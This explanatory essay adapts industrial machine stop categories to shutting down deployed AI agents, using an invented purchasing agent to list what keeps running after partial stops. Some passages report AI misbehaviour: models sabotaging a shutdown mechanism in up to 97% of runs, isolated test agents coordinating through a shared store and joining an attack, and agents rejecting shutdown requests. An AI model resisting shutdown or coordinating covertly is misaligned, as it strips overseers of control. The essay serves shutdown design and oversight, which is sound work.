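# What Counts as Turning an AI System Off: Industrial Stop Categories Applied to Deployed AI

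## How industry grades the ways a machine can stop

An AI system in everyday use is rarely a single program. Its central part is a model, which takes in text or other data and produces an answer. A scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, calls it in a loop and carries out the actions specified in its output, such as sending an email or changing a database record. The deployment consists of the model, the scaffold, and the tools, schedules, task queues, saved data and access rights that the service needs. These parts run separately, so an operator can stop one and leave the rest running. For example, a job scheduled last week may still run at midnight after the model has stopped answering users.

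Machine builders have long had to decide what must be true for a machine to count as off, because a machine, like an AI system, can be off in more than one sense. A motor can keep spinning after its current is cut, or stand still with current in its windings. Industrial standards therefore grade the ways a machine may stop, and they separately set how reliably the stop must work. These standards were written for moving machinery, so applying the grades to AI software is an analogy, and each step of it needs its own argument.

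### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Industry grades the ways a machine can stop using the stop categories in IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The three categories differ in what happens to the power. Suppose a motor moves a conveyor belt at 2 metres per second. The motor takes its current from a drive, a box of electronics that regulates the motor's speed and position, and the drive takes its electricity from the building's supply.

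In a category 0 stop, the energy supply to the motor is cut immediately. Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives, calls this an uncontrolled shut-down in *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), since nothing controls the motion after the cut. The belt coasts until friction or a mechanical brake stops it. If the belt is moving at 2 metres per second and friction alone slows it by half a metre per second each second, it takes 4 seconds and 4 metres to stop. The motor then has no torque to hold anything in place.

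A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes. The drive slows the motor along a planned ramp and cuts the power only once the motor has stopped. With braking of 4 metres per second squared, the belt stops in half a second, after travelling half a metre. It ends in the same state as after a category 0 stop, but in an eighth of the time. Cutting the power immediately is therefore not always the quickest way to stop a machine, and for a heavy one it can be the slowest.

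Category 2 begins with the same ramp, but the power stays on afterwards. The drive maker Lenze says in *Stop categories* that the motor "remains in speed and/or position control". The belt looks the same as it did after the other two stops, but the motor resists if someone pushes the belt, and the belt can start again at once.

| Stop category | Power to the motor | Motion | Control | Live at the end |
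|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Coasts, or a mechanical brake acts | Ends with the cut | Nothing that can turn the motor |
| 1 | Kept for braking, then cut | Follows a ramp to standstill | Lasts until standstill | Nothing that can turn the motor |
| 2 | Kept throughout | Follows a ramp to standstill | Continues | Motor, drive and position control |

The category numbers are labels and do not rank quality. Lenze warns against confusing them with the safety categories of EN 954-1, an older standard for control systems. A designer chooses the stop category by evaluating the risks of the particular machine. Where a machine has both a category 0 and a category 1 stop, Kollmorgen gives priority to category 0. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies the same scheme to a robot arm, which in a category 2 stop stays on its programmed path while it slows down and keeps its drive power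 after it has stopped.

The current edition is the sixth, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), with an amendment from 2021. The IEC still included it in the complete series it put on sale in July 2026 as *Safety of machinery* (2026). A seventh edition is in preparation, and its committee draft cleared its stage in February 2026, according to the project record for IEC's *Safety of machinery*. Europe uses the 2016 text with modifications. The German standards body DIN published its version, with the amendment, in June 2026 as *Safety of machinery* (2026).

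### The same stops inside a drive

IEC 60204-1 describes how a machine stops, and IEC 61800-5-2 describes what the drive does to stop it. The current version of IEC 61800-5-2 is the second edition, *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2016), which the IEC committed to leaving unchanged until 2026. Four of the functions it defines are relevant here.

Safe torque off (STO) keeps the motor from receiving any power that could produce a turning force. Safe stop 1 (SS1) slows the motor and then triggers STO. Safe stop 2 (SS2) slows the motor and then switches to safe operating stop (SOS), in which the motor stays energised while the drive checks that it remains still. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Information concerning the stop categories in accordance with EN 60204-1* matches STO to category 0, SS1 to category 1 and SS2 to category 2. Universal Robots, however, describes some of its category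 2 stops as SS1 types, so a buyer can't rely on the label and has to check what the drive does after standstill.

Schneider Electric, another manufacturer, explains in *Definitions* that STO gives a category 0 stop without interrupting the supply voltage. The drive's electronics stay on, but the drive can no longer produce motion. Somebody at risk of electric shock therefore needs a different function, emergency off, in which electromechanical switches disconnect the machine's electrical supply. Kollmorgen lists it separately from emergency stop, which deals with dangerous movement.

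Safe Torque Off (STO) does not brake the motor. Schneider Electric describes it as a way to prevent an unintended start and tells users to keep people out of the area while the machine coasts.

Synapticon's *Safe stop functions* describes two versions of SS1, which differ in the evidence they require before triggering STO. The timed version, SS1-t, needs no position sensor. It triggers STO after a fixed interval "regardless of whether the motor is already at a standstill", which guarantees that the torque will be gone by a certain moment. The ramp-monitored version, SS1-r, uses a sensor to compare the actual slowing with a minimum rate. It triggers STO only after the speed has stayed below a threshold for a set time, so it also shows that the motor has stopped moving.

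The braking phase can be the weak part of a category 1 stop. In the Schneider Electric drive that *Definitions* covers, the slowdown is neither safety-relevant nor monitored, and it doesn't work as defined if the power fails or the drive detects an error. The slowdown will probably work, but the designer makes the stop dependable by adding an external safety device that cuts the power after a delay.

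SOS also has a fallback. The drive keeps monitoring position and speed, and it triggers STO if the position leaves a narrow window or the speed exceeds a limit. According to Synapticon, SOS is useful because the axis can resume immediately after SS2, whereas after STO it loses its position reference and has to find it again. However, because the motor is held in place under power, the standstill depends on working electronics.

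### The emergency stop

An emergency stop takes one human action to start and overrides the machine's other functions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the rules for emergency stops in ISO 13850. The third edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is still the published edition, although ISO opened a periodic review of it on 15 October 2025.

The emergency stop function must be available at all times and in every operating mode. It takes priority over all the machine's other functions, except that under ISO's rules it may not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. Once someone presses the button, the stop command stays in effect until a person resets it by hand, and until then no start command may affect the stopped operations. The reset must be intentional, and it must only allow the machine to be started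 again without starting it, so resuming work takes two separate human acts.

The second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), made a manual reset and a latch compulsory. The latch keeps the button engaged after it has been pressed. Without it, the stop command would end when the operator let go. The 2006 text also covers buttons on portable control panels, which a worker can unplug. Because a disconnected red button looks just like a working one, ISO asks for care to avoid confusion between active and inactive devices. On a large installation, a button may also cover only one predetermined section of the machinery, which ISO calls the button's span of control.

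ISO also requires a design that lets a person decide to press the button without considering "the resultant effects", so the designer has to weigh the consequences in advance. A worker who has to wonder whether the stop will ruin a batch or drop a load on a colleague will hesitate when there may be no time to.

An emergency stop can be of category 0 or category 1. Kollmorgen gives only those two, and Lenze reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode. Category 2 is excluded because it leaves the motor with enough power to move, so the belt stays still only as long as the sensor, the drive and the control program all work correctly. ISO counts the malfunction or failure of any part of the machine among the causes of an emergency. That part may be the control system itself, in which case a category 2 stop would depend on the faulty part to keep the belt still.

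A category 1 stop also relies on the control system, but only during the ramp, and the timed version of SS1 cuts power when its timer runs out, whatever the belt is doing. If the timer on the half-second ramp runs for 0.6 seconds and the braking fails completely, the belt travels 1.2 metres at full speed before the timer cuts power, then coasts its 4 metres. A category 0 stop would have avoided the first 1.2 metres. The choice between the two depends on how likely the ramp is to fail and how much worse coasting is than braking.

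ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids its use as a substitute for safeguards. Somebody has to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button. If that takes one second, a belt running at 2 metres per second moves 2 metres before the stop begins. An interlock, a switch that senses whether a guard is closed, sends a stop command as soon as the guard opens, without anyone having to decide to stop the machine. ISO exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

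ISO adds that the emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start. A technician who climbs into the machine needs lockout, which prevents restart until an authorised person removes it.

### When cutting the power creates the danger

So far the motor has driven a horizontal belt, which stays where it is once it has stopped. If the motor instead raises and lowers a heavy load, a category 0 stop has a different effect. The motor's torque is the only thing holding the load up, so the load falls when the drive removes that torque.

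A stop command that leaves a load unsupported sets off a new movement, because the load falls. Without friction, it falls a distance of ½*gt*² in a time *t*, where *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared. It drops 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second and 44 centimetres in three tenths, by which time it is moving at nearly 3 metres per second. On a real axis, friction and gearing slow the fall.

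A mechanical brake can hold a vertical load once the drive stops supplying torque. Synapticon notes that a vertical axis needs controlled deceleration before the brake closes, so the drive slows the load under power and removes torque only after the brake has taken the weight. If the drive removes torque first, the load falls until the brake closes. Builders commonly use a brake that a spring closes and an electric current holds open, so that it also grips when the power fails. IEC 61800-5-2 includes a function for controlling the brake, called safe brake control, alongside the stopping functions.

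The same difficulty arises outside lifting. ISO notes that magnetic chucks, the electromagnets that hold a metal workpiece while a tool cuts it, may have to keep running through an emergency stop. Switching off the magnet along with the motor could throw the workpiece across the room. An emergency stop therefore removes power that can cause harmful motion but leaves on any power that prevents it. Engineers call the condition that a stop must reach and hold the safe state, and they have to define it in advance for each machine. For the raised load, it means that the load is at rest, the brake is closed and the motor has no torque. The absence of power is only one part of that state, and a chemical plant that must keep cooling a reactor after shutdown may need a safe state in which much of the equipment is still running.

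### Normal, operational and emergency stops in European law

The standards describe how to build a stop. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets out which stops a machine must have and sorts them by purpose into three types.

A normal stop brings the machine safely to a complete standstill. The stop control has priority over the start controls, and once the machine or its hazardous functions have stopped, the energy supply to the actuators concerned (the motors and other parts that produce movement) must be shut off. Category 0 and category 1 stops both end with that supply off.

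The law allows manufacturers to provide an operational stop, which leaves the energy on, where the work requires it, but the machine must then monitor and maintain the stop condition. A category 2 stop followed by SOS fits this description closely, since SOS is a monitored standstill under power.

The emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The other requirements match ISO's rules: the command persists until someone overrides it, releasing the device allows a restart but does not start the machine, and the device is a backup to other safeguards. An emergency stop is defined by its purpose, which a designer meets with a category 0 or 1 stop, so it is not a fourth stop category.

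Under the regulation, a machine that has stopped for any reason may restart only when someone deliberately operates a control. Machines in automatic mode may restart without intervention, but only where this creates no hazard. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once the command has been given. Losing or regaining power or a network connection must not create a hazard, such as an unexpected start or a falling part or workpiece. A suspended load therefore needs its brake during a power cut as well as when someone presses the stop button. The regulation also requires a means of isolating a machine from all its energy sources, but certain circuits may stay connected, for example to hold parts or protect information, if the manufacturer takes special steps to keep operators safe.

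The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. In December 2026, Directive 2006/42/EC, which it replaces, still covers new machines, but some of the regulation's provisions already apply. For example, the requirements for the bodies that assess machines took effect in January 2024, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. There is no overlap period, according to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by the testing company TÜV NORD, so the date a machine reaches the market determines which law covers it.

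This law already covers AI, but only narrowly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, the change moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's general AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. They apply to AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as software that detects a person near a blade. A machine is usually an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves. An AI service that handles a company's invoices from a data centre has no such parts, and the Machinery Regulation doesn't require it to have a stop of any category.

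One of the regulation's requirements is still a useful model for such a service. Where machines work together, the manufacturer must design the stop controls so that they can halt "all related equipment" whose continued operation may be dangerous. An engineer can find the conveyor's related equipment by walking the length of the belt. An AI model's related equipment consists of schedulers, queues, running copies and accounts with other companies, and someone has to list it before a stop control can halt it.

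## Listing the parts of a deployed AI system that have to stop

Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that such a switch for AI is still mostly an aspiration. An AI agent, a deployment that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, often runs on machines owned by different companies, and some of its programs exist to restart the others. The simplest way to list its parts is to follow one task from beginning to end.

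### One task, from request to payment

In this invented example, a manufacturer leaves its routine purchasing to an agent. A scheduled program checks the warehouse every hour. When it finds that ball bearings are running low, it adds the task "buy 500 bearings" to a queue, which holds work until a program is free to do it. A worker, which is one running copy of the scaffold, takes the task and opens a session for it.

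The rest of the task is a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent. The purchasing agent works the same way. The scaffold writes a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the task. It sends the prompt to a model server, a program that holds the model's weights in memory and answers requests. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set and that determine the model's output for a given input. The server returns either a final message or a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs.

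Here the first output is a call to the tool that searches supplier catalogues. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the server. The next output might be a purchase order, and the one after that a payment. An output can also request a sub-agent, which is another session that handles part of the task, such as comparing three quotes. The loop ends when the server returns a message without a tool call, such as a note that the bearings will arrive on Thursday. According to Bolin, the agent may have made hundreds of tool calls by then.

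A tool call for a payment moves no money by itself. The scaffold has to send the request to a payment company with a credential, the password or digital key that opens the account. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) builds a legal argument on the point that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. Revoking the credential or closing the account will therefore block the payment whatever the model produces. The deployment's credentials, network routes and tool permissions make up its power to act.

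Bolin's account also shows that the unfinished task is in the scaffold's records. The coding agent sends the whole conversation with every request, so the model server doesn't have to store the task between requests, and any other server with the same weights could produce the next step. The server may cache its computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, but losing the cache only makes the next request slower. The scaffold may also keep a memory, files of notes that later sessions can read, such as a warning that one supplier always delivers late.

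### The purchasing agent's parts and numbers

The manufacturer runs its own copy of the model on machines it rents from a cloud provider. It has 24 replicas (identical running copies of the model server), 12 in each of two regions. A region is a group of data centres in one area. A third region, on standby, holds the weights but has no running replicas. If either main region stops responding, a failover rule automatically starts replicas in the standby region.

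The scaffold runs as 6 workers with 10 sessions each, so 60 sessions are open at once. Another 400 tasks wait in the queue. A supervisor program monitors the workers and replaces any that crash. Three schedules add tasks: an hourly stock check, a nightly comparison of invoices with deliveries, and a monthly renewal of standing orders. Employees can also add tasks by hand.

A pending trigger is anything that will start work later without a new human decision. The purchasing agent's pending triggers include the 400 queued tasks, the three schedules, the failover rule and the supervisor.

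The agent has five tools, which search supplier catalogues, place purchase orders, send email, update the accounts database and pay suppliers. It makes two payments a minute, averaging $900 each, or $108,000 an hour. To pay a supplier, a worker uses its credential to obtain an access token, a temporary pass valid for 60 minutes. The payment company checks whether the token has expired, but not whether anyone has revoked it.

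### Parts that replace one another

Engineers try to build agents so that a crash doesn't lose the task, which also makes the task harder to end. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's move to such a design. Its first design put the scaffold, the session's records and the sandbox (a closed environment for running model-written code) into a single container, a package of software that runs as a unit. If the container failed, the session was lost.

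Anthropic then separated the session log, the scaffold and the sandbox. When a scaffold crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. If a sandbox dies, the scaffold treats the failure as an ordinary tool error, and the model's next output can call for a new sandbox. The session now survives the loss of the scaffold, the sandbox or both, whereas destroying one container ended it in the first design. The purchasing agent also keeps its session logs outside the workers, so a replacement worker can pick up a half-finished order.

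For many tools, the scaffold also no longer handles credentials. A separate program called a proxy fetches them from a secure vault and calls the outside service. An inventory of that system has to include the vault and the proxy, because destroying every scaffold would leave the credentials intact.

Closing an agent's window may not stop the agent either. Background sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keep running after the user closes the terminal, according to the company's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*. Some sessions sleep between scheduled runs. If a user's reply can't reach a session, the software saves it and delivers it as the next prompt when the session's process restarts. The saved reply is a pending trigger that few people would think to list.

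The screen that shows these sessions leaves out the sub-agents they start, as well as interactive sessions in other terminals until the user moves them to the background. Claude Code's experimental feature for teams of agents has a similar gap. Once every agent on the panel is idle, the idle rows disappear after 30 seconds, although the agents are still running, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. An agent can also reject a shutdown request from the lead agent, in which case the user has to stop that agent directly. The team's task list stays on disk after the session ends and is available if the session is resumed. Even an accurate status screen is therefore a poor substitute for an inventory.

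### Seven places to halt an agent

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, lists six sites where someone can halt a running agent. The table shows what a halt at each site achieves and who usually controls it. He warns that the list is incomplete and that its order is not a shutdown sequence.

| Site | What a halt achieves | What can continue | Usual controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
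| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The scaffold may retry, or use another tool or route | Deployer, the firm using the agent |
| The scaffold's server | The scaffold shuts down | The scaffold can start again elsewhere, and the model still serves other callers | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The scaffold, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
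| The compute hardware | No access to the processors | Processors already in use, since export controls cover acquisition and not operation | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The local equipment loses electricity | Effects on outside systems | Utility or data centre |

The usual controller may not be the actual one. The purchasing agent's manufacturer runs its own model servers, so it can stop them without asking anyone, whereas a firm that buys answers from a model provider can only stop sending requests. The last row is also less certain than it looks, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*).

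Halting the agent at any of these sites does not reverse what it has already done. An email stays sent, and a supplier who has received an order will ship it. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping, which also includes changes inside the deployer's own systems, such as a wrong entry in the accounts database.

In a footnote, Perez adds a seventh site, the channel through which agents communicate. He bases this on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their channel was a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. An inventory of only official message systems would have omitted it. It is safer to list every place where one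 agent can write and another can read, based on their actual permissions.

None of the seven sites in Perez's table is a queue or a schedule. He notes elsewhere that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. But someone who worked only from the table could halt the purchasing agent's workers at 11 p.m. and overlook the nightly invoice job, which would still add tasks for any worker that restarted.

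The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a comparable scheme in November 2026. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) sorts interventions into levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications, and gives more attention than Perez does to how much each action disrupts. At the network level, an operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many, and at the infrastructure level, disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control of the switch, who may not be the developer or owner of the technology.

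The CSET levels help someone choose the least disruptive action that will end an incident, and Perez's table shows what that action will leave running. Feldgoise and colleagues also tell decision-makers to ask who owns the action and how to reach the owner. Blocking the purchasing agent's route to the payment company, for example, would disrupt very little, but the agent could still place orders and send emails that commit the manufacturer to pay later.

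Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." He is right about a company that controls its servers and has only one set of them. But if the purchasing agent's operator unplugs one main region, the 12 replicas in the other keep answering, and the failover rule starts more in the standby region. Vermeer's broader advice on isolating a system assumes that defenders know where it is running, which an inventory records.

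### Drawing up the inventory

The following procedure is a proposal and comes from no standard. It combines Perez's question of what keeps running with the CSET question of who controls the switch, and adds the triggers and copies that can undo a stop. The person making the inventory answers five questions about each part:

1. Who owns it, and who can actually stop it at three in the morning? These may be different people, or different companies.
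2. What can start it? The answer includes people, other programs and every pending trigger.
3. What can it change? The answer should follow the part's permissions, since its instructions may be much narrower.
4. Where are its copies? These include running replicas, standby copies, backups and any other holder of the same credential.
5. What survives its loss? This covers work in progress, effects on other systems, and saved state, meaning any stored data from which the work could resume.

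The payment tool can move money out of the manufacturer's account. The payment company owns the service, but the manufacturer's finance department holds the account and can ask for it to be frozen. Each of the six workers keeps its own token and can start a payment with a tool call, as can anyone else who has a valid token. If the connection to the tool fails, the workers' tokens remain valid until they expire, and every payment that the payment company has already accepted goes ahead.

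Listing the parts is harder than answering the questions about each one. A system diagram may leave some out, so it is better for an engineer to start from the changes the agent has made outside itself, using records that other people keep, such as the bank statement, the suppliers' order books and the mail server's log. The engineer can then trace each change to a credential, the credential to a program, and the program to whatever started it. For example, a payment for bearings leads to a token, then to a worker, then to the supervisor that launched the worker and the queue that supplied the task, and finally to the hourly stock check.

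Each answer to question 2 is either a person or another part, and any part not yet on the list gets its own row. The list is complete once every starter is either a person or a part already on it. The answers to question 4 need the same treatment, because the standby region has never made a payment and so would not appear on a bank statement. It would appear on the cloud provider's bill, which lists every machine and storage space the manufacturer rents.

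The records have to cover more than a month, or they may not include the monthly renewal. Even a careful inventory goes out of date, sometimes within a single task. Many agents get their tools through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change the list of tools it provides mid-conversation. He also notes that the sandbox around the coding agent's own command tool does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits. In Claude Code, once someone has switched on agent teams, a team can form without the user asking for one. The inventory therefore has to include anything that can create new parts, with a limit on what those parts may do.

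### What keeps running when one part stops

The table applies the inventory to the purchasing agent. Each row assumes that the operator stops only the part in the first column, while all 60 sessions are busy and every pending trigger is still active.

| The only part stopped | What still runs or can start again | What happens to payments |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 replicas in one region | 12 replicas in the other region, all 6 workers, and new replicas in the standby region | They continue, perhaps more slowly |
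| All 24 replicas | The workers, the tool calls already issued, and new replicas in the standby region | Those already requested go through, and new ones begin when the standby region answers |
| All 6 workers | 24 idle replicas, the schedules, and the supervisor, which starts new workers from the session logs | Those already sent go through, and new ones begin with the new workers |
| The queue | The 60 open sessions | They continue until those sessions finish |
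| The three schedules | The 60 open sessions, the 400 queued tasks, and anything employees add | They continue until that work runs out |
| The payment credential | The other four tools, and any access token issued before the credential was revoked | They can continue for up to 60 minutes |
| The stored weights, deleted from disk in all three regions | 24 replicas, which already hold the weights in memory | They continue as before |

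Revoking the payment credential prevents workers from obtaining new tokens, but the tokens they already hold keep working until they expire. If all six workers renewed their tokens just before the operator revoked the credential, the agent could go on paying for nearly an hour. At its usual rate, it would make 120 payments totaling $108,000. A faulty agent could spend more, because the tokens don't limit it to that rate.

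Stopping all 24 replicas comes closest to what most people mean by turning off an AI. For a few minutes the model would answer no requests, and a status page for the two main regions would correctly show no replicas running. But the hourly stock check would still add tasks to the queue, and the workers would keep retrying their requests until the standby region started and answered them.

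## Defining the three stop categories for an AI system

IEC 60204-1 defines stop categories for machines, but no standard defines them for AI systems. The trade publication TechTarget finds "no single approach or overarching design standard" even for the simpler device that companies call an AI kill switch. The five conditions and three categories below are therefore a proposal, by analogy with the machinery standards.

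### Computation and the power to act

Cutting the current to a motor stops it from driving anything, though the belt may coast and a raised load may fall. An AI deployment has no single supply that an operator can cut to the same effect. The operator has to both remove the deployment's power to act and stop its computation, meaning the running of the model, the scaffold and the programs around them.

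Stopping only an AI system's computation does not stop actions that no longer depend on it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that every process in a system can be idle while a credential, a scheduled job or an operation prepared at another company can still take effect. If the operator only kills the purchasing agent's programs, the payment company still completes the payments it has already accepted, and the nightly invoice schedule can start the work again.

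Removing only the power to act leaves 60 sessions querying the model and retrying failed tool calls. Any credential missing from the inventory still works, and the sessions can act again as soon as someone restores access. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), a study of whether agents obey halt signals, treats obedience as voluntary and recommends stopping a running agent through enforcement, such as killing processes and revoking credentials.

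### Five conditions for "off"

Under this proposal, a deployment is off when all five of these conditions hold at the same time:

1. No action by the deployment reaches the outside.
2. No component of the deployment executes.
3. No pending trigger can start a component.
4. Conditions 1 to 3 hold for every known replica, including standby copies.
5. Restart needs a deliberate human act.

Condition 1 needs a definition of when an action reaches the outside. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of how agent software handles stop commands, defines this as the action's commit point, after which the tool can no longer take the action back on its own. For an email, the commit point is when the tool hands it over for delivery. If a firewall blocks the email before then, condition 1 still holds, but the program that tried to send it breaks condition 2.

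Unlike condition 3, condition 5 covers people who start the agent without meaning to. When an employee adds the task "buy 20 boxes of gloves", the task isn't a pending trigger, because a person decided to add it. But if the task wakes a worker, the agent restarts even though the employee only meant to order gloves.

Condition 4 says "known" because an operator can't stop or inspect a copy that nobody has recorded, so no one could support a claim that every copy in the world has stopped. The reliability of a claim that all known copies have stopped depends on the operator's inventory of copies.

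### Categories 0, 1 and 2

The categories differ in what happens to work in progress and what remains afterwards. Each has a time limit, because without one, a stop that took a week would still count. The limits in the table are invented for the purchasing agent, and another operator would choose different ones.

| Stop category | Work in progress | Power to act | Computation | Limit for the purchasing agent |
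|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abandoned | Removed at once | Removed at once | All five conditions hold within 60 seconds |
| 1 | Finished or rolled back | Kept for the wind-down, then removed | Kept for the wind-down, then removed | 15 minutes for the wind-down, then 60 seconds to reach all five conditions |
| 2 | Held | Blocked, though credentials may remain | Kept ready | No action reaches the outside after 60 seconds, and any later activity triggers category 0 |

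In a category 0 stop, the operator cuts off the system's ability to act and its computation at the same time, without waiting for any task to finish. For the purchasing agent, this means blocking the network routes out of all three regions, revoking the payment credential, and killing the 6 workers, the supervisor and the 24 replicas. The operator also disables the failover rule and the three schedules, and closes the queue so that neither the 400 waiting tasks nor a new one can start a worker. The agent usually makes two payments in 60 seconds, worth $1,800. The 60 sessions end at whatever step they have reached, so one may have placed an order that is never recorded in the accounts database.

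In a category 1 stop, the operator first blocks new work by closing the queue and disabling the schedules. The 60 open sessions get 15 minutes to finish or roll back, which means undoing the completed steps of an unfinished task. A session that has ordered bearings but not paid for them can pay or cancel the order, and one that is still comparing quotes can simply end. After 15 minutes, or earlier if every session has ended, the operator carries out the category 0 steps. At the usual rate, 30 payments totaling $27,000 could go through during the wind-down.

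The wind-down timer works like the one in SS1-t, which doesn't wait for the motor to stop. It has to run outside the deployment because an AI system, unlike a motor, might interfere with it. Perez recounts experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. He cautions that such tests are stylised and don't show how common the behaviour is. Even so, an agent with 15 minutes of working credentials should have no way to extend them.

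In a category 2 stop, the operator halts all outside action but keeps computation, credentials or saved state ready. The purchasing agent's replicas stay loaded and its sessions are preserved, so work can resume without reloading the model or rebuilding any task. A separate monitor watches for activity, such as a request to the model, an attempted tool call, a task leaving the queue or a login with the agent's credentials. If it detects any, it triggers category 0, just as a drive in SOS removes torque when the motor moves. Losing contact with the deployment should also trigger category 0, because the monitor can then no longer verify that the agent is inactive. The operator also has to suspend the schedules, or the hourly stock check will trip the monitor.

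Retained credentials make a category 2 stop convenient, but they are also its main weakness. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a monitor that withdraws a coding agent's temporary access once the subtask that needed it is over. The monitor rejected all ten later attempts to reuse the access, while a comparison system that granted the same access but never withdrew it allowed all ten. An operator who keeps credentials through a category 2 stop should therefore block their use at a point the scaffold doesn't control.

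An emergency stop for an AI system should be category 0 or 1, under the same rule that applies to machinery, because a category 2 stop leaves so much ready to run.

### What everyday claims amount to

People usually say what they did to stop an AI system, such as closing the chat or revoking the key, and rarely describe the condition the system is in afterward. The table compares five such claims with the proposed categories and shows what each step achieves on its own.

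| Claim | No outside action | No execution | No pending trigger | Every known replica | Deliberate restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chat window | No | No | No | No | No |
| Revoked API key | Only actions that need that key | No | No | Only for that key | Only for that key |
| Paused agent | Depends on the software | No | Often not | Depends on the software | Depends on the software |
| Withdrawn model | No | Only the provider's model servers | No | Only the provider's copies | For the model only |
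| Deleted model | No | No | No | No | Only if no copy survives |
| Category 2 in force | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except for execution | Yes |
| Category 0 or 1 completed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Closing a chat window disconnects a person from the system. That may be enough for a simple chatbot, which does nothing until the next message. If the system is an agent, its background sessions continue, and the person has lost the easiest way to notice them.

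An API key is a credential that a program sends to identify itself to another company's service. Once a key is revoked, the service refuses it everywhere, including from copies of the agent that nobody knew about. But revoking the key may not cancel other credentials that the agent obtained with it, or stop work that the service has already accepted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and entitlements. After revocation alone, an agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other services, which the paper calls a dormant threat.

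"Paused" is the least reliable of the five claims. Khan tested six agent frameworks, the ready-made scaffolds that developers build on. Five can pause a run until a person approves an action, but in all five, another action scheduled alongside the approval request went ahead during the pause. That action had already happened by the time the person could reject the plan. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one of the frameworks, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the pause took effect during it, while none of the 331 independent actions scheduled for later steps did.

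The fault therefore follows a strict rule, and a developer can design around it. It is less clear how often the fault causes harm. When live models chose the actions, an action got through in 215 of 1,200 runs, but on more natural customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear. A pause counts as a category 2 stop only if it holds back every action and something outside the scaffold checks that it does.

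In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from them. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, so the weights had survived and people had decided to restart the models. A customer's agent built on Fable 5 would have lost its model but kept its scaffold, schedules and credentials. If the scaffold was set to switch to another model when one failed, the agent could have carried on working.

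Deleting a model doesn't end the replicas already running from memory. Once those end, no new ones can start unless someone has a backup, but the scaffold could still call a different model. *AI Debris* (2026) calls it a misconception that retiring an AI system ends its influence, which can persist in people's behaviour and decisions. For instance, a buyer might keep favouring a supplier that the agent wrongly ranked first.

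### Where the analogy strains

A coasting belt slows down steadily, and an engineer can calculate how far it will travel. A tool call that makes a payment doesn't slow down gradually, because the payment goes through either in full or not at all. Suppose each payment takes three seconds from request to acceptance, and the system makes two a minute at random times. On average, 0.1 payments are in progress at any moment, so about one stop in ten will occur during at least one payment, and the operator may not know which stops those were.

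Software often reports a stop before its last action is finished. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes testing his own scaffold by interrupting a 30-second command from the keyboard. In all three trials, the scaffold immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and completed its change. Khan found that in each of the six frameworks, at least one kind of tool could complete its action after the software had reported a cancellation.

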